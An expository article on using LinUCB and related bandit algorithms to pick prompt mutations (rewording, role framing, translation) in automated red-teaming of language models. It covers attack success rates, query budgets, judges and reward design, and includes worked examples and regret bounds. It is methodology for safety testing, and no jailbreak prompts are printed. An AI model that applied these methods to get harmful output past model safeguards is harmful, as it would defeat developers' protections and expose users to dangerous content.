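# Choosing attack mutations with LinUCB in automated red-teaming of language models

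## Automated red-teaming and the choice of the next mutation

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it produce harmful output, so that its developer learns where it fails. In automated red-teaming, software does most of this work. It takes a request that the model should refuse, rewrites it, sends the result to the model and checks the answer, often thousands of times. The software usually has several ways to rewrite a request and must pick one at each step. LinUCB (linear upper confidence bound) is a rule for picking. It predicts each option's chance of success from known features and adds a bonus for options whose prediction is still uncertain.

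### One cycle of the test

The *target* is the language model under test. The *judge* is the classifier or model that classifies the target's response as harmful or not. A *mutation* rewrites a prompt in a given style or form, for instance by rewording it, framing it as role-play or translating it. The *seed* is the prompt or template that a mutation is applied to.

In each *attempt*, the program picks a request from a test set, then picks a mutation, applies it to the seed and sends the mutated prompt to the target. The judge reads the response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The program records the request, the mutation and the verdict, then starts the next attempt.

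In the notation of *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a mutation turns a base prompt P into a new prompt P′, and the judge maps the response, together with P rather than P′, to 0 or 1. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) also gives the judge the base prompt, because a mutated prompt may hide the harmful intent that the judge has to detect.

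### Success rates and budgets

Researchers usually summarize a run by its *attack success rate* (ASR). In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) define ASR as the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful, and find that 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed report it. Many studies instead measure the proportion of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds.

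The two counts can differ greatly. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with p = 0.01 and K = 392, where that chance is 98%, so the same target would have an ASR of 1% by attempt and 98% by request.

Verdicts also depend on the judge. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same responses from two models and got ASRs from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. A program that learns which mutation to use has only the judge's verdicts to learn from, so the choice of judge affects what it learns as well as the ASR it reports.

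The *query budget* is the maximum number of queries that the tester can send to the target, either over the whole run or for each request. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a per-request budget. The program tries attacks on a request in some order until one succeeds or it has made K attempts. The corresponding measure, Success@K, is the share of requests for which at least one of the first K attempts succeeds. With 30 attacks in the pool and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the target, simply ordering the attacks by their past success rates gave a Success@1 of 36%, a Success@3 of 69% and a Success@5 of 77%.

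### Why not try everything?

Testing every technique on every request takes too many queries. With 70 techniques and 1,000 requests, an exhaustive test takes 70,000 queries for a single target, and each response also needs a verdict. A program that makes one attempt per request needs 1,000 queries. Shukla and colleagues ran an exhaustive test for research purposes, trying 70 techniques on 11,279 requests. This took about 790,000 queries for each of 15 targets and produced roughly 12 million responses to judge. Pools of techniques can also be far larger. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, one public collection holds about 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 tactics, and pairing a query with two tactics allows more than 8 trillion combinations.

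The best technique changes with the target, so a tester can't find it once and reuse it everywhere. On OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, a technique that ranked among the strongest across models reached an ASR of only 6%, while a learning rule that Shukla and colleagues ran on the same pool reached 49%.

Another shortcut is to test every technique on a small sample and keep the winner. If the whole budget is 1,000 queries, 70 techniques get about 14 requests each. For a technique with a true success rate of 30%, the measured rate then has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, which is too large to separate it from one at 20%. Using a larger sample, Shukla and colleagues looked for an ordering of the requests that would make this shortcut fail. They found one on which it settled on a technique with an ASR of 5.1%, while a learning rule given the same ordering reached 67.2%.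 Because they sought out that ordering, the gap shows how badly the shortcut can fail, not how it usually performs. In a more typical comparison, with one attempt per request, the best of their rules that learn only from the chosen technique's result brought a 37% gain in ASR over picking at random.

### The multi-armed bandit

Statisticians call this kind of problem a *multi-armed bandit*, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each option is an *arm*, and pulling it yields a *reward*, here usually 1 when the judge reports success and 0 otherwise. The program receives only the reward of the arm it chose, so the rewards the other arms would have given remain unknown.

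This creates a conflict between *exploitation*, using the arm that looks best so far, and *exploration*, trying other arms in case one is better. A program that only exploits can get stuck on an inferior arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Suppose the program starts by estimating 50% for each, tries the worst arm first and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that arm is now above 50% and the other two estimates are still 50%, so it may keep choosing the worst arm indefinitely.

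*Regret* measures the cost of not knowing the best arm in advance. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, define it over T rounds as

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_t(a_t^*) - r_t(a_t) \,\big]$$

where the program's choice in round t is $a_t$, the option with the highest expected reward in that round is $a_t^*$, and $r_t(a)$ is the reward that arm a pays in round t. Take an invented target on which role framing succeeds 30% of the time, rewording 20% and translation 10%. Over 1,000 attempts, role framing alone would bring 300 expected successes. Picking at random would bring 200, so its regret is 100.

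Regret depends only on how many attacks succeed, so a run that finds one weakness 300 times scores the same as a run that finds 300 different ones, although a developer would much prefer the second. Only 11 of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed evaluate attack diversity.

### Three simple rules

**Epsilon-greedy.** With probability 1 − ε the program picks the arm with the highest average reward so far, and with probability ε it picks an arm at random. In the invented example, with ε = 0.1, a program that has already identified role framing as the best arm still picks at random in a tenth of its attempts, so it loses about one success per 100 attempts for as long as the run lasts. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the length of the run, as Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. They address this by shrinking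 ε as attempts accumulate. In their simulations, a well-tuned version of this was almost always the best rule, but a badly tuned one deteriorated quickly. Epsilon-greedy also does worse when there are many poor arms, because it explores all of them equally, and a pool of 70 mutations may well contain many.

**UCB1.** This rule, which Auer and colleagues introduced, has no random element. The program tries every arm once and from then on picks the arm with the largest value of

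$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average reward of arm j, $n_j$ is the number of times the program has tried it, and n is the number of attempts so far. The second term is an *exploration bonus*. It is large for arms with few attempts and shrinks as evidence comes in. Suppose that after 100 attempts role framing has 18 successes in 60, rewording 6 in 30 and translation 1 in 10. The values are about 0.69, 0.75 and 1.06, so UCB1 tries translation next, the mutation with the worst record and the fewest attempts.

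Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 grows only with the logarithm of n, which over a long run is far better than growth in proportion to n. Red-teaming runs may be too short for this bound to be useful. With the success rates of the invented example, the bound at 1,000 attempts is about 830 lost successes, but even a program that chose translation every time would lose only 200. The bound drops below the regret of random picking only after about 11,000 attempts. UCB1's actual regret can be much lower than the bound, but for a budget of a few thousand queries, the evidence for using it has to come from experiments.

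**Thompson sampling**, which dates from 1933, is the oldest of the three rules. For each arm, the program keeps two counts, α for successes and β for failures, both usually starting at 1. These counts define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates between 0 and 1 that narrows as the counts grow. Before each attempt, the program draws one random value from each arm's distribution and picks the arm with the highest value. It then adds 1 to that arm's α if the attempt succeeds, or to its β if the attempt fails.

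Russo and colleagues compare how Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy explore in an example with three arms. Two arms have had 1,000 tries each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has had five tries with two successes. Thompson sampling picks the first arm about 82% of the time, the third about 18% and the second almost never, because the second has practically no chance of being the best. Epsilon-greedy would explore the second and third arms equally often.

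The starting counts can also reflect results from earlier tests. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, an attack with a past success rate p starts at α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1. This history counts as much as five attempts, so new results soon outweigh it.

### Seeing features before the choice

A *contextual bandit* differs from the bandits above only in that the program receives a vector of features, called the *context*, before it chooses. In red-teaming, the features might encode the topic, length or meaning of the request.

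Context helps only if the best mutation varies from request to request. Suppose half the requests concern fraud and half concern medicine, role framing succeeds on 40% of the fraud requests and 10% of the medical ones, and translation has the opposite rates. Without context, both mutations average 25%, and no rule for choosing between them can do better. A program that uses the topic can reach 40%. If role framing were the better choice for both topics, knowing the topic would not improve the choice, and the program would have used attempts to learn about a feature it did not need.

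*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* provides modest evidence that such information is useful. When a language model read each request and reordered the attacks to suit it, Success@1 on GPT-5.2 rose from 36% to 39% and Success@3 from 69% to 74%. But the language model also read descriptions of the attacks and the target, so the request may account for only part of the gain.

### From software testing and news pages to red-teaming

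The cycle of mutating, running and recording comes from *fuzzing*, a way of testing software by feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs. *SLOPT* (2022) describes a cycle in which the fuzzer chooses a seed, applies a mutation operator and runs the program. An adaptive fuzzer then updates its choices using feedback such as which parts of the code the input reached. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) treats 16 mutation operators as the arms of a bandit and uses their past success to learn how often to apply each. Red-teaming tools follow the same cycle but test a language model instead of a program. Their feedback is less clear because the harmfulness of a response has to be judged, whereas a fuzzer can directly record which code an input reached.

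Li and colleagues designed LinUCB to choose news articles for visitors to Yahoo's front page. The arms were articles, the context described the visitor and the article, and a click was a reward of 1. On a dataset of more than 33 million events, LinUCB brought 12.5% more clicks than a standard context-free bandit, and its advantage grew when data were scarcer. The larger advantage with scarce data is encouraging for red-teaming, where every observation requires a query. But the finding comes from readers clicking on headlines, and a target's refusals may not depend on features in the same way.

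Most published red-teaming systems use methods other than LinUCB. *Red-Bandit* (2025) uses context-free UCB and epsilon-greedy to choose among attack styles, each a separately trained add-on to the attacking model. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) picks mutations by Q-learning, using a table with a value for each pairing of an original template and a mutation, so its only context is the template's identity. *REPRO* (2026) describes the choice of mutation as a contextual bandit problem and starts with 37 hand-written strategies, but it relies on Beta counts combined with feedback from an analysis of failures, not on a linear model.

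Other systems use *neural bandits*, which *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes as a way to avoid the linear assumption. The main example in red-teaming is *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), from the bank Capital One. Its bandit is a network of around 2,200 parameters that predicts success from numerical representations of the query and the tactic. Help Net Security reports that over 10,000 trials it more than doubled the ASR of random combination on three open-weight targets. This comparison with random choice doesn't show whether a linear model would have done as well.

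Direct evidence on LinUCB is scarce. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) includes it among several bandits that choose how to rewrite a query, but the aim is to reduce a model's factual errors rather than find harmful output. The only direct test on jailbreaks appears to be by Shukla and colleagues, who ran LinUCB and context-free rules on the same pool of 70 techniques.

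## How LinUCB scores, chooses and updates

LinUCB treats a mutation's chance of success as a weighted sum of features that the program knows before the attempt. Li and colleagues write this as

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t,a} \mid x_{t,a}] = x_{t,a}^\top \theta_a^*$$

Here $x_{t,a}$ is the context for arm a in round t, a list of d numbers, and $\theta_a^*$ is a list of d weights. If the first feature always equals 1, its weight acts as the arm's base success rate, and the other weights raise or lower that rate depending on the request. The program cannot observe the weights, so it estimates them from the results of its attempts.

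### Estimating the weights

Ordinary least squares would pick the weights whose predictions come closest to the recorded rewards. It breaks down early in a run, when an arm has had fewer attempts than there are features and many sets of weights fit equally well. Li and colleagues use *ridge regression* instead, which adds a penalty for large weights. For a single arm, it finds the θ that minimizes

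$$\sum_{s} \left(r_s - x_s^\top \theta\right)^2 + \|\theta\|^2$$

where the sum runs over the attempts made with that arm. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Big(I + \sum_s x_s x_s^\top\Big)\,\theta = \sum_s r_s x_s$$

If A is the matrix on the left and b is the vector on the right, the estimate is $\hat\theta = A^{-1}b$. The identity matrix I comes from the penalty and ensures that A has an inverse even before the first attempt, when A = I, b = 0 and every prediction is 0.

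After each attempt, the program adds $xx^\top$ to A and $r x$ to b only for the arm it used, so it doesn't need to store old attempts. A failure has r = 0, so it leaves b unchanged but still enlarges A, which moves the prediction for that context towards zero.

If the constant 1 is the only feature, then after n attempts with k successes, A is n + 1 and b is k, so the estimate is k/(n + 1). This is the success rate the arm would have if it had failed one extra time.

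### What the bonus measures

In each round, the program computes a score for every arm and picks the highest:

$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

The first term is the predicted success rate, and the second is the exploration bonus, where α is a number the tester sets. The square root is large when the arm's past attempts provide little information about contexts like x, and it shrinks as the program tries the arm in similar contexts. Li and colleagues also interpret the square root in Bayesian terms, as the standard deviation of the predicted success rate when $A_a^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance of the weights.

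An attempt reduces a mutation's bonus by the same amount whether it succeeds or fails, because A contains only contexts. If $x^\top A^{-1}x$ equals v before an attempt in context x, it equals v/(1 + v) afterwards. Two mutations tried in the same contexts have the same bonus even if one always succeeded and the other always failed. This is convenient when a tester sends many attempts in parallel, because the program can update A as soon as it sends a prompt and add to b once the verdict arrives.

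With the constant as the only feature, LinUCB's bonus for a mutation tried n times is α/√(n + 1), which is close to UCB1's bonus without the logarithm. In the earlier example, role framing had 18 successes in 60 attempts, rewording 6 in 30 and translation 1 in 10. With α = 1, LinUCB scores them 0.42, 0.37 and 0.39 and picks role framing, whereas UCB1 picked translation. LinUCB with α = 1 explores much less because UCB1's bonus includes the factor √(2 ln N), which is about 3 after N = 100 total attempts.

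### Four attempts by hand

Suppose α = 1 and the pool has two mutations, rewording (R) and role framing (F). The context is x = (1, z), where z is 1 for a technical request and 0 for any other. The table gives each score as prediction plus bonus.

| Round | x | Score of R | Score of F | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | R, by tie-break | failure |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0 + 1.225 = 1.225 | 0 + 1.414 = 1.414 | F | success |
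| 3 | (1, 0) | 0 + 0.707 = 0.707 | 0.333 + 0.816 = 1.150 | F | failure |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0 + 1.225 = 1.225 | 0.600 + 0.775 = 1.375 | F | |

In round 1 both arms have A = I and b = 0, so they tie at 1. The program breaks the tie in favour of R, which fails. For R, b stays at zero and A becomes

$$A_R = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Round 2 brings a technical request. R's prediction is still 0, and its bonus is √(1/2 + 1) = 1.225. The earlier failure reduced the uncertainty about R's base rate, but the program has no evidence on how R does with technical requests, so the second feature contributes its full 1. F is untried and has a bonus of √2 = 1.414. The program picks F, and it succeeds. Now

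$$A_F = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \hat\theta_F = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 \\ 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The single success could be due to F's base rate or to the request being technical. Ridge regression splits the credit equally between them.

The request in round 3 is not technical. F's prediction is 1/3 and its bonus is √(2/3) = 0.816, for a total of 1.150, while R has only its bonus of √(1/2) = 0.707. The program picks F again, and this time it fails:

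$$A_F = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \hat\theta_F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The failure lowered F's estimated base rate from 0.33 to 0.2 and raised its weight for technical requests from 0.33 to 0.4, because F has now succeeded on a technical request and failed on another kind. The prediction for technical requests still dropped from 0.67 to 0.6, because it is the sum of the base rate and that weight.

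The request in round 4 is also technical. F scores 0.6 + √(3/5) = 1.375 and R scores 1.225, so the program picks F for the third time. If F fails, its score for technical requests drops to 0.987, and the program picks R for the next one.

### Setting α

Any positive α would produce the same history in the table, but the choice in round 4 depends on α. Above α = 1.33, LinUCB chooses R because its larger bonus outweighs F's better record. At α = 2, for example, R scores 2.449 and F scores 2.149.

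Li and colleagues propose α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), where δ is the accepted probability that a prediction misses the true rate by more than the bonus. They say this value may be too large in some applications and that tuning α may bring more reward. When they varied α on one day of Yahoo traffic (about 4.7 million events), clicks during learning often rose and then fell as α increased, because the program missed good articles when α was small and wasted visits on poor ones when it was large.

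Shukla and colleagues used the formula with δ = 0.01, which gives α ≈ 2.63. They also scaled every context to length 1, so each untried mutation starts with a score of 2.63. A mutation that succeeds on its first attempt then scores 2.36 for a request with the same features, which is lower than any untried mutation. If the requests resemble one another, the program therefore begins a run with 70 mutations by trying nearly all of them.

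A red-teamer rarely has millions of events for tuning. Li and colleagues describe a way to test settings on records from an earlier run, provided that run picked its arms uniformly at random. The program replays the records and keeps only those where the rule under test would have picked the same arm. With K arms it keeps about one record in K, so for 70 mutations a simulated run of 1,000 attempts needs about 70,000 records, as many as testing all 70 mutations on 1,000 requests would produce. Tuning α this way makes sense only if the records already exist or the setting will be used in many later runs.

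### What can go into the context

Any number can be a feature if it is available before the program chooses a mutation. The length of the target's answer to the mutated prompt, for example, can't be used because the target answers after that choice.

The simplest feature is the request's category, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the others. If the context contains nothing else, LinUCB keeps a separate success record for each pair of category and mutation, and the bonus is α/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times that pair has been tried. LinUCB is then much the same as running a separate UCB rule in each category. In Li and colleagues' data, the visitor features mostly recorded which of five groups a visitor was closest to. LinUCB's click rate there was 1.795 times that of random choice, hardly better than the 1.781 times achieved by running a separate UCB rule in each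 group.

A feature can change the choice only if its effect differs between mutations. Shukla and colleagues labelled each request as simple or complex, depending on the expertise needed to write it. Complex requests had a success rate about 9 percentage points higher on average across techniques, and up to 26 points higher with some techniques. Because the gap varies between techniques, the label is a plausible feature, like z in the worked example. The request's topic looks like a less promising feature. When they trained their rules on five of six domains and tested them on the sixth, average ASR changed by at most about 6 points, which suggests that mostly the same techniques work across domains.

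Text embeddings represent meaning as numbers, so the tester doesn't have to choose categories. Shukla and colleagues embed the mutated prompt, so the context differs from arm to arm. Before each choice, the program has to write and embed all 70 versions of the request, which takes computing time but no queries to the target. Their LinUCB keeps separate weights for each mutation, and whatever the mutation adds to every prompt probably acts much like a constant feature for that arm.

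Hand-picked properties of the text are a middle option between categories and embeddings. *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to tag ordinary questions with 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether the question contains a negation or requires specialist knowledge. A bandit then picks one of five ways to rewrite the question to make the answer more accurate. Thompson sampling beat the unmodified question on 87.5% of questions with the features and 81.7% without them. But the features were not essential to a good result, since EXP3, which uses no context, reached 86.5%, close to LinUCB's 86.9% with the features. The learned weights are still easy to read. For example, expanding a question helped most when it required specialist knowledge.

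If the tester makes several attempts on the same request, the context can also include the type of the last refusal, such as a flat refusal, a change of subject or a partial answer. The first attempt needs its own value, "no refusal yet". This feature could be informative, but it depends on which mutation the program tried before, which conflicts with one of the premises below.

The target's identity adds no information, because it is the same in every round of a run and so duplicates the constant. It becomes useful if one program learns from attempts on several targets.

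Features also need similar scales. If the second feature is the number of words in the request and a request has 500 words, an untried arm has a bonus of about 500α, which outweighs any difference in success rates. Shukla and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each context vector by its norm.

### Separate or shared weights

In the version described so far, which Li and colleagues call *disjoint*, each arm has its own A, b and weights, so an attempt with one mutation updates only that mutation's values. With 70 mutations and d features, the program must estimate 70 × d weights.

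Shukla and colleagues trained on 9,036 requests with one attempt each, or about 129 attempts per mutation if the program spreads them evenly. The table shows the effect of this many attempts for three context sizes, assuming α = 2.63 and context vectors of length 1 that point equally often in all d directions.

| Features per mutation | Weights in total | Attempts per weight | Share of a true difference that the prediction reflects | Bonus after 129 attempts |
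|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 420 | 21.5 | 96% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 7,000 | 1.3 | 56% | 1.74 |
| 768 | 53,760 | 0.17 | 14% | 2.43 |

The fourth column shows the effect of the ridge penalty, which shrinks weights towards zero when there is little data. With 768 features, a common size for text embeddings, LinUCB estimates that a mutation is only about 3 points better than another after 129 attempts each, when it is actually 20 points better. The bonus has hardly fallen from its initial 2.63, so the program keeps spreading its attempts almost evenly. Real embeddings are less evenly spread than this, particularly if all the prompts are harmful requests with the same mutation, and LinUCB learns faster when the contexts are similar. Still, a program that keeps separate weights for each mutation needs many more attempts to learn from long embeddings.

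Li and colleagues shortened their context from 1,193 numbers per visitor to five group memberships and a constant. They formed the groups by using click records from an earlier month to find which visitors liked similar articles. A red-teamer could shorten the context in the same way using results from earlier targets, if techniques that work on similar requests to those targets also work on such requests to the new target.

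The alternative is to share weights between arms. *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) presents both versions. In the shared version, all arms use the same A, b and weights, and differ only in their features. The context must therefore describe the mutation as well as the request, for example by including the mutation's family, its length or whether it changes the language.

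If the worked example had a third arm F′, another role framing, and F won its ties with F′, rounds 1 to 3 would go as before. In round 4, with separate weights, the untried F′ scores 1.414 and F scores 1.375, so the program tries F′. If F and F′ share their weights and have the same features, both score 1.375, because everything learned about F also applies to F′. In a pool with twenty variants of role framing, sharing weights could save many attempts, but it would also hide a variant that works much better than the rest, unless some feature sets it apart.

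The context needs products of request features and mutation features, such as "technical request and role framing". If the two sets were only listed one after the other, the request would add the same amount to every mutation's predicted score, and the predicted ranking of the mutations would never depend on the request. Li and colleagues multiply each of six visitor features by each of six article features to get 36 shared features. In red-teaming, the same design would need 36 weights for any number of mutations, while giving each of 70 mutations its own six weights would take 420.

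Their *hybrid* version combines both approaches, with 36 shared weights plus six separate ones per article. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, the hybrid got 20.1% more clicks than epsilon-greedy, and the disjoint version got 12% more. With all the data, the disjoint version did better, with a 12.5% gain over epsilon-greedy compared with the hybrid's 8.4%. Red-teaming budgets are small by Yahoo's standards, which favours sharing weights, but only if the mutation features capture what makes a mutation work.

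Computing time matters little in this choice because a query to a language model usually takes far longer. The computation grows linearly with the number of arms and at most with the cube of the number of features, and the program need not recompute the inverse matrices after every update.

### Regret bounds

Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, analysed the version with shared weights. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T rounds with K arms and d features is at most of the order of

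$$\sqrt{T d \,\ln^3\!\big(K T \ln(T)/\delta\big)}$$

Because the upper bound grows more slowly than T, the loss per attempt approaches zero as T grows. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a total loss below the order of √(Td) when d² is at most T. The upper bound still applies when each arm has its own weights, if the weights of all arms are joined into one list, but K × d then replaces d.

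This theorem covers SupLinUCB, a variant that Chu and colleagues analyse in place of the plain LinUCB that people run. The proof requires the rewards behind each estimate to be independent of one another. Plain LinUCB doesn't guarantee this, because a success affects which arm the program tries next, and so which results enter later estimates. SupLinUCB sorts rounds into about ln T groups and computes each estimate from one group only. Each round starts at the first group with all arms. At group s, if some arm's bonus exceeds 2⁻ˢ, the program picks that arm and adds the result to group s. If all the bonuses are smaller, it drops the arms that score clearly below the best one and moves on to the next group. Once every bonus is below 1/√T, it picks the arm with the highest score and doesn't add the result to any group. Whether a result enters a group thus depends on the bonuses and not on the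 rewards in that group, which restores independence.

SupLinUCB leaves most of its data out of each estimate, which is a serious drawback when every result requires a query. Chu and colleagues say that plain LinUCB is probably good enough in practice. Shukla and colleagues quote the SupLinUCB bound for LinUCB, although they ran the plain algorithm with separate weights. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) later removed some of the logarithmic factors from the bound, again for a variant of SupLinUCB.

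Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, dealt with the dependence directly. They list Li and colleagues among several groups who had overlooked it. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in all rounds at once:

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta_t - \theta^*)^\top A_t\, (\hat\theta_t - \theta^*)} \;\le\; R\sqrt{2 \ln \frac{\sqrt{\det A_t}}{\delta}} + S$$

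R limits the size of the noise and S limits the length of θ*. If α is at least as large as the right-hand side, no prediction is off by more than LinUCB's bonus. Plain LinUCB with this α, which grows during the run, is essentially the algorithm that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues study, and its regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. *AdaLinUCB* (2019) uses the same technique to derive a bound for LinUCB by name. The bound has a factor of d where SupLinUCB's has √d, so with 36 features it is about six times worse, but it applies to an algorithm that uses all its data.

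Testers can check their α against the theorem. For rewards of 0 or 1, R is 1/2. With S = 1, δ = 0.01, 36 shared features and 9,036 attempts, the right-hand side can reach about 8.2. For the same δ, the formula from Li and colleagues gives 2.63 regardless of the number of features or attempts, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover a run with that value.

The guarantee would be of little use at this scale anyway. With the same numbers, the regret bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, which has explicit constants, is about 44,000 lost successes, but a run of 9,036 attempts cannot lose more than 9,036. The bound falls below the number of attempts only after roughly 620,000 attempts. As with UCB1, the case for using LinUCB in red-teaming has to be based on experiments.

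Theory also gives a reason to explore less. *Truncated LinUCB for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2022) constructs problems on which LinUCB's regret grows at least as fast as d² (log T)² because it explores too much. A version that drops the bonus after a number of rounds proportional to d log T has regret of order d log T on those problems. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' advice to tune α instead of relying on the formula.

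### The premises

The bounds hold only under certain conditions, and a LinUCB run on a language model may break several of them.

1. The expected reward is linear in x. Some list of weights has to give the exact success rate in every context, which is a strong demand on the behaviour of a language model. Chu and colleagues call this *realizability* and leave the case without it as an open problem. The bonus depends on it as much as the prediction does: Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that choosing by upper confidence bounds can fail for more general classes of models.

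2. The noise has zero mean given the past. Once the program knows the context and everything that happened before, the reward may differ from its expected value only by chance. Shukla and colleagues set their targets to give the same response whenever they receive the same prompt, so the noise in their runs comes from differences between requests that the features miss. It averages out if the requests arrive in random order. If the hardest requests of a category come first, the errors all go the same way for a while, and the bonus does not allow for that.

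3. The weights stay fixed during the run. LinUCB never forgets, and a result from the first round counts as much as one from the last. If the developer updates the target halfway through, old results keep pulling the estimates towards a model that no longer exists.

4. The features and the weights are bounded. The tester can make sure of the first part by scaling. In the worked example, (1, 1) has length 1.41, so the contexts would have to shrink by that factor to meet the limit of 1 that Chu and colleagues set. The length of θ* is unknown, and the tester has to assume a value for S.

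5. Earlier choices do not affect later contexts. Chu and colleagues let an adversary pick the contexts, but only without reacting to the program's choices. The theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues survives even if the contexts do react, but regret then means less. It compares the program with the best choices in the contexts that actually arose, and a better program might have reached more favourable ones. This happens when the context includes the last refusal, or when the program applies a new mutation to an already mutated prompt.

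6. The goal is total reward. Regret gives no credit for variety among the weaknesses found, or for an accurate estimate of how often the target fails.

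## How the outcome of an attempt becomes a reward

LinUCB's update needs one number r for each attempt, but the target returns text. A judge has to turn that text into r, and the program has to decide which arm to update with it. Suppose the program applied role framing to a request about fraud, and the target gave a vague partial answer with a warning. A strict judge returns 0, a lenient one returns 1, and a graded one might return 0.3. The update then adds 0, x or 0.3x to role framing's b, and any error in r stays in b for the rest of the run.

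### Binary verdicts and graded scores

Judges differ in what they count as a success. The judge in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) counts any attempt to comply, even an incomplete or incorrect one. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) has a model score responses from 1 to 5 and counts only a 5 as a success. The vague answer about fraud would probably count as a success under the first criterion but not the second.

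*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six common judges. Four return a yes or no, and the other two, StrongREJECT and JADES, return a score between 0 and 1. StrongREJECT scores a refusal as 0. It rates any other response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, then rescales and averages the two ratings. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

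LinUCB predicts a success rate if it learns from binary rewards and an average score if it learns from graded ones, and the two can rank mutations differently. Suppose one mutation always draws a partial answer that scores 0.4, while another draws a full answer that scores 1 in 30% of attempts and a refusal that scores 0 in the rest. The average scores are 0.4 and 0.3, so graded rewards favor the first mutation. If success means a score above 0.5, binary rewards favor the second, because the first never succeeds.

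This conflict may be rare in practice. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each, and had a model score the responses by StrongREJECT's rules. For every attack and model, the average score was within about 5 percentage points of the share of requests that scored above 0.5. Nearly all the scores were therefore probably close to 0 or 1, and such scores give the program little more information than a yes-or-no verdict would.

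Some attempts produce no verdict, for example because the judge model refuses to process harmful text. Mu used a judge model without refusal training to reduce this problem. The program should leave out an attempt with no verdict rather than count it as a failure of the mutation. If the program has already added $xx^\top$ to A, it should subtract it.

### The original request or the mutated one

A judge that compares the response with the mutated prompt can teach the program to make requests harmless. Suppose a rewording turns a request for help with fraud into a question about how banks detect fraud, and the target answers it in full. The response fulfils the mutated prompt but not the original request. If rewording has this effect on 60% of requests, the judge could give it a success rate of at least 60%. Role framing, which leaves the request intact and succeeds 20% of the time, would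 look much worse.

A mutation can remove the harm from a query, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) judges each response against the original query. A response to a rewrite that is no longer harmful fails the test. *CoP* (2025) does the same, but also rates the mutated prompt's similarity to the original query from 1 to 10, because its rewriting model sometimes drifted away from the original intent. This rating doesn't depend on the target's response, so a program could use it to discard a bad mutation before sending it to the target.

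The judge also has to check that the response answers the request. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks with a keyword judge, which counts any response without a known refusal phrase as a success. By this measure, translation into languages with little training data succeeded on 96.0% of requests, the highest rate of the eight attacks, but by StrongREJECT's rules it succeeded on 2.7%, the lowest. Of the 50 responses they read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. A bandit that learned from the keyword judge would have used most of its attempts on translation.

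Model judges can make a similar mistake. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) shows an off-topic response that a model judge scored as a successful jailbreak. The paper instead has a model read only the response and infer what request it would answer. Another step checks whether the inferred request matches the original or one of several decoys.

### Credit when a prompt carries several mutations

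Many red-teaming tools put successful mutated prompts back into the pool as new seeds. A prompt may then have gone through rewording, role framing and shortening before it succeeds, and the program needs a rule for which of these mutations to reward.

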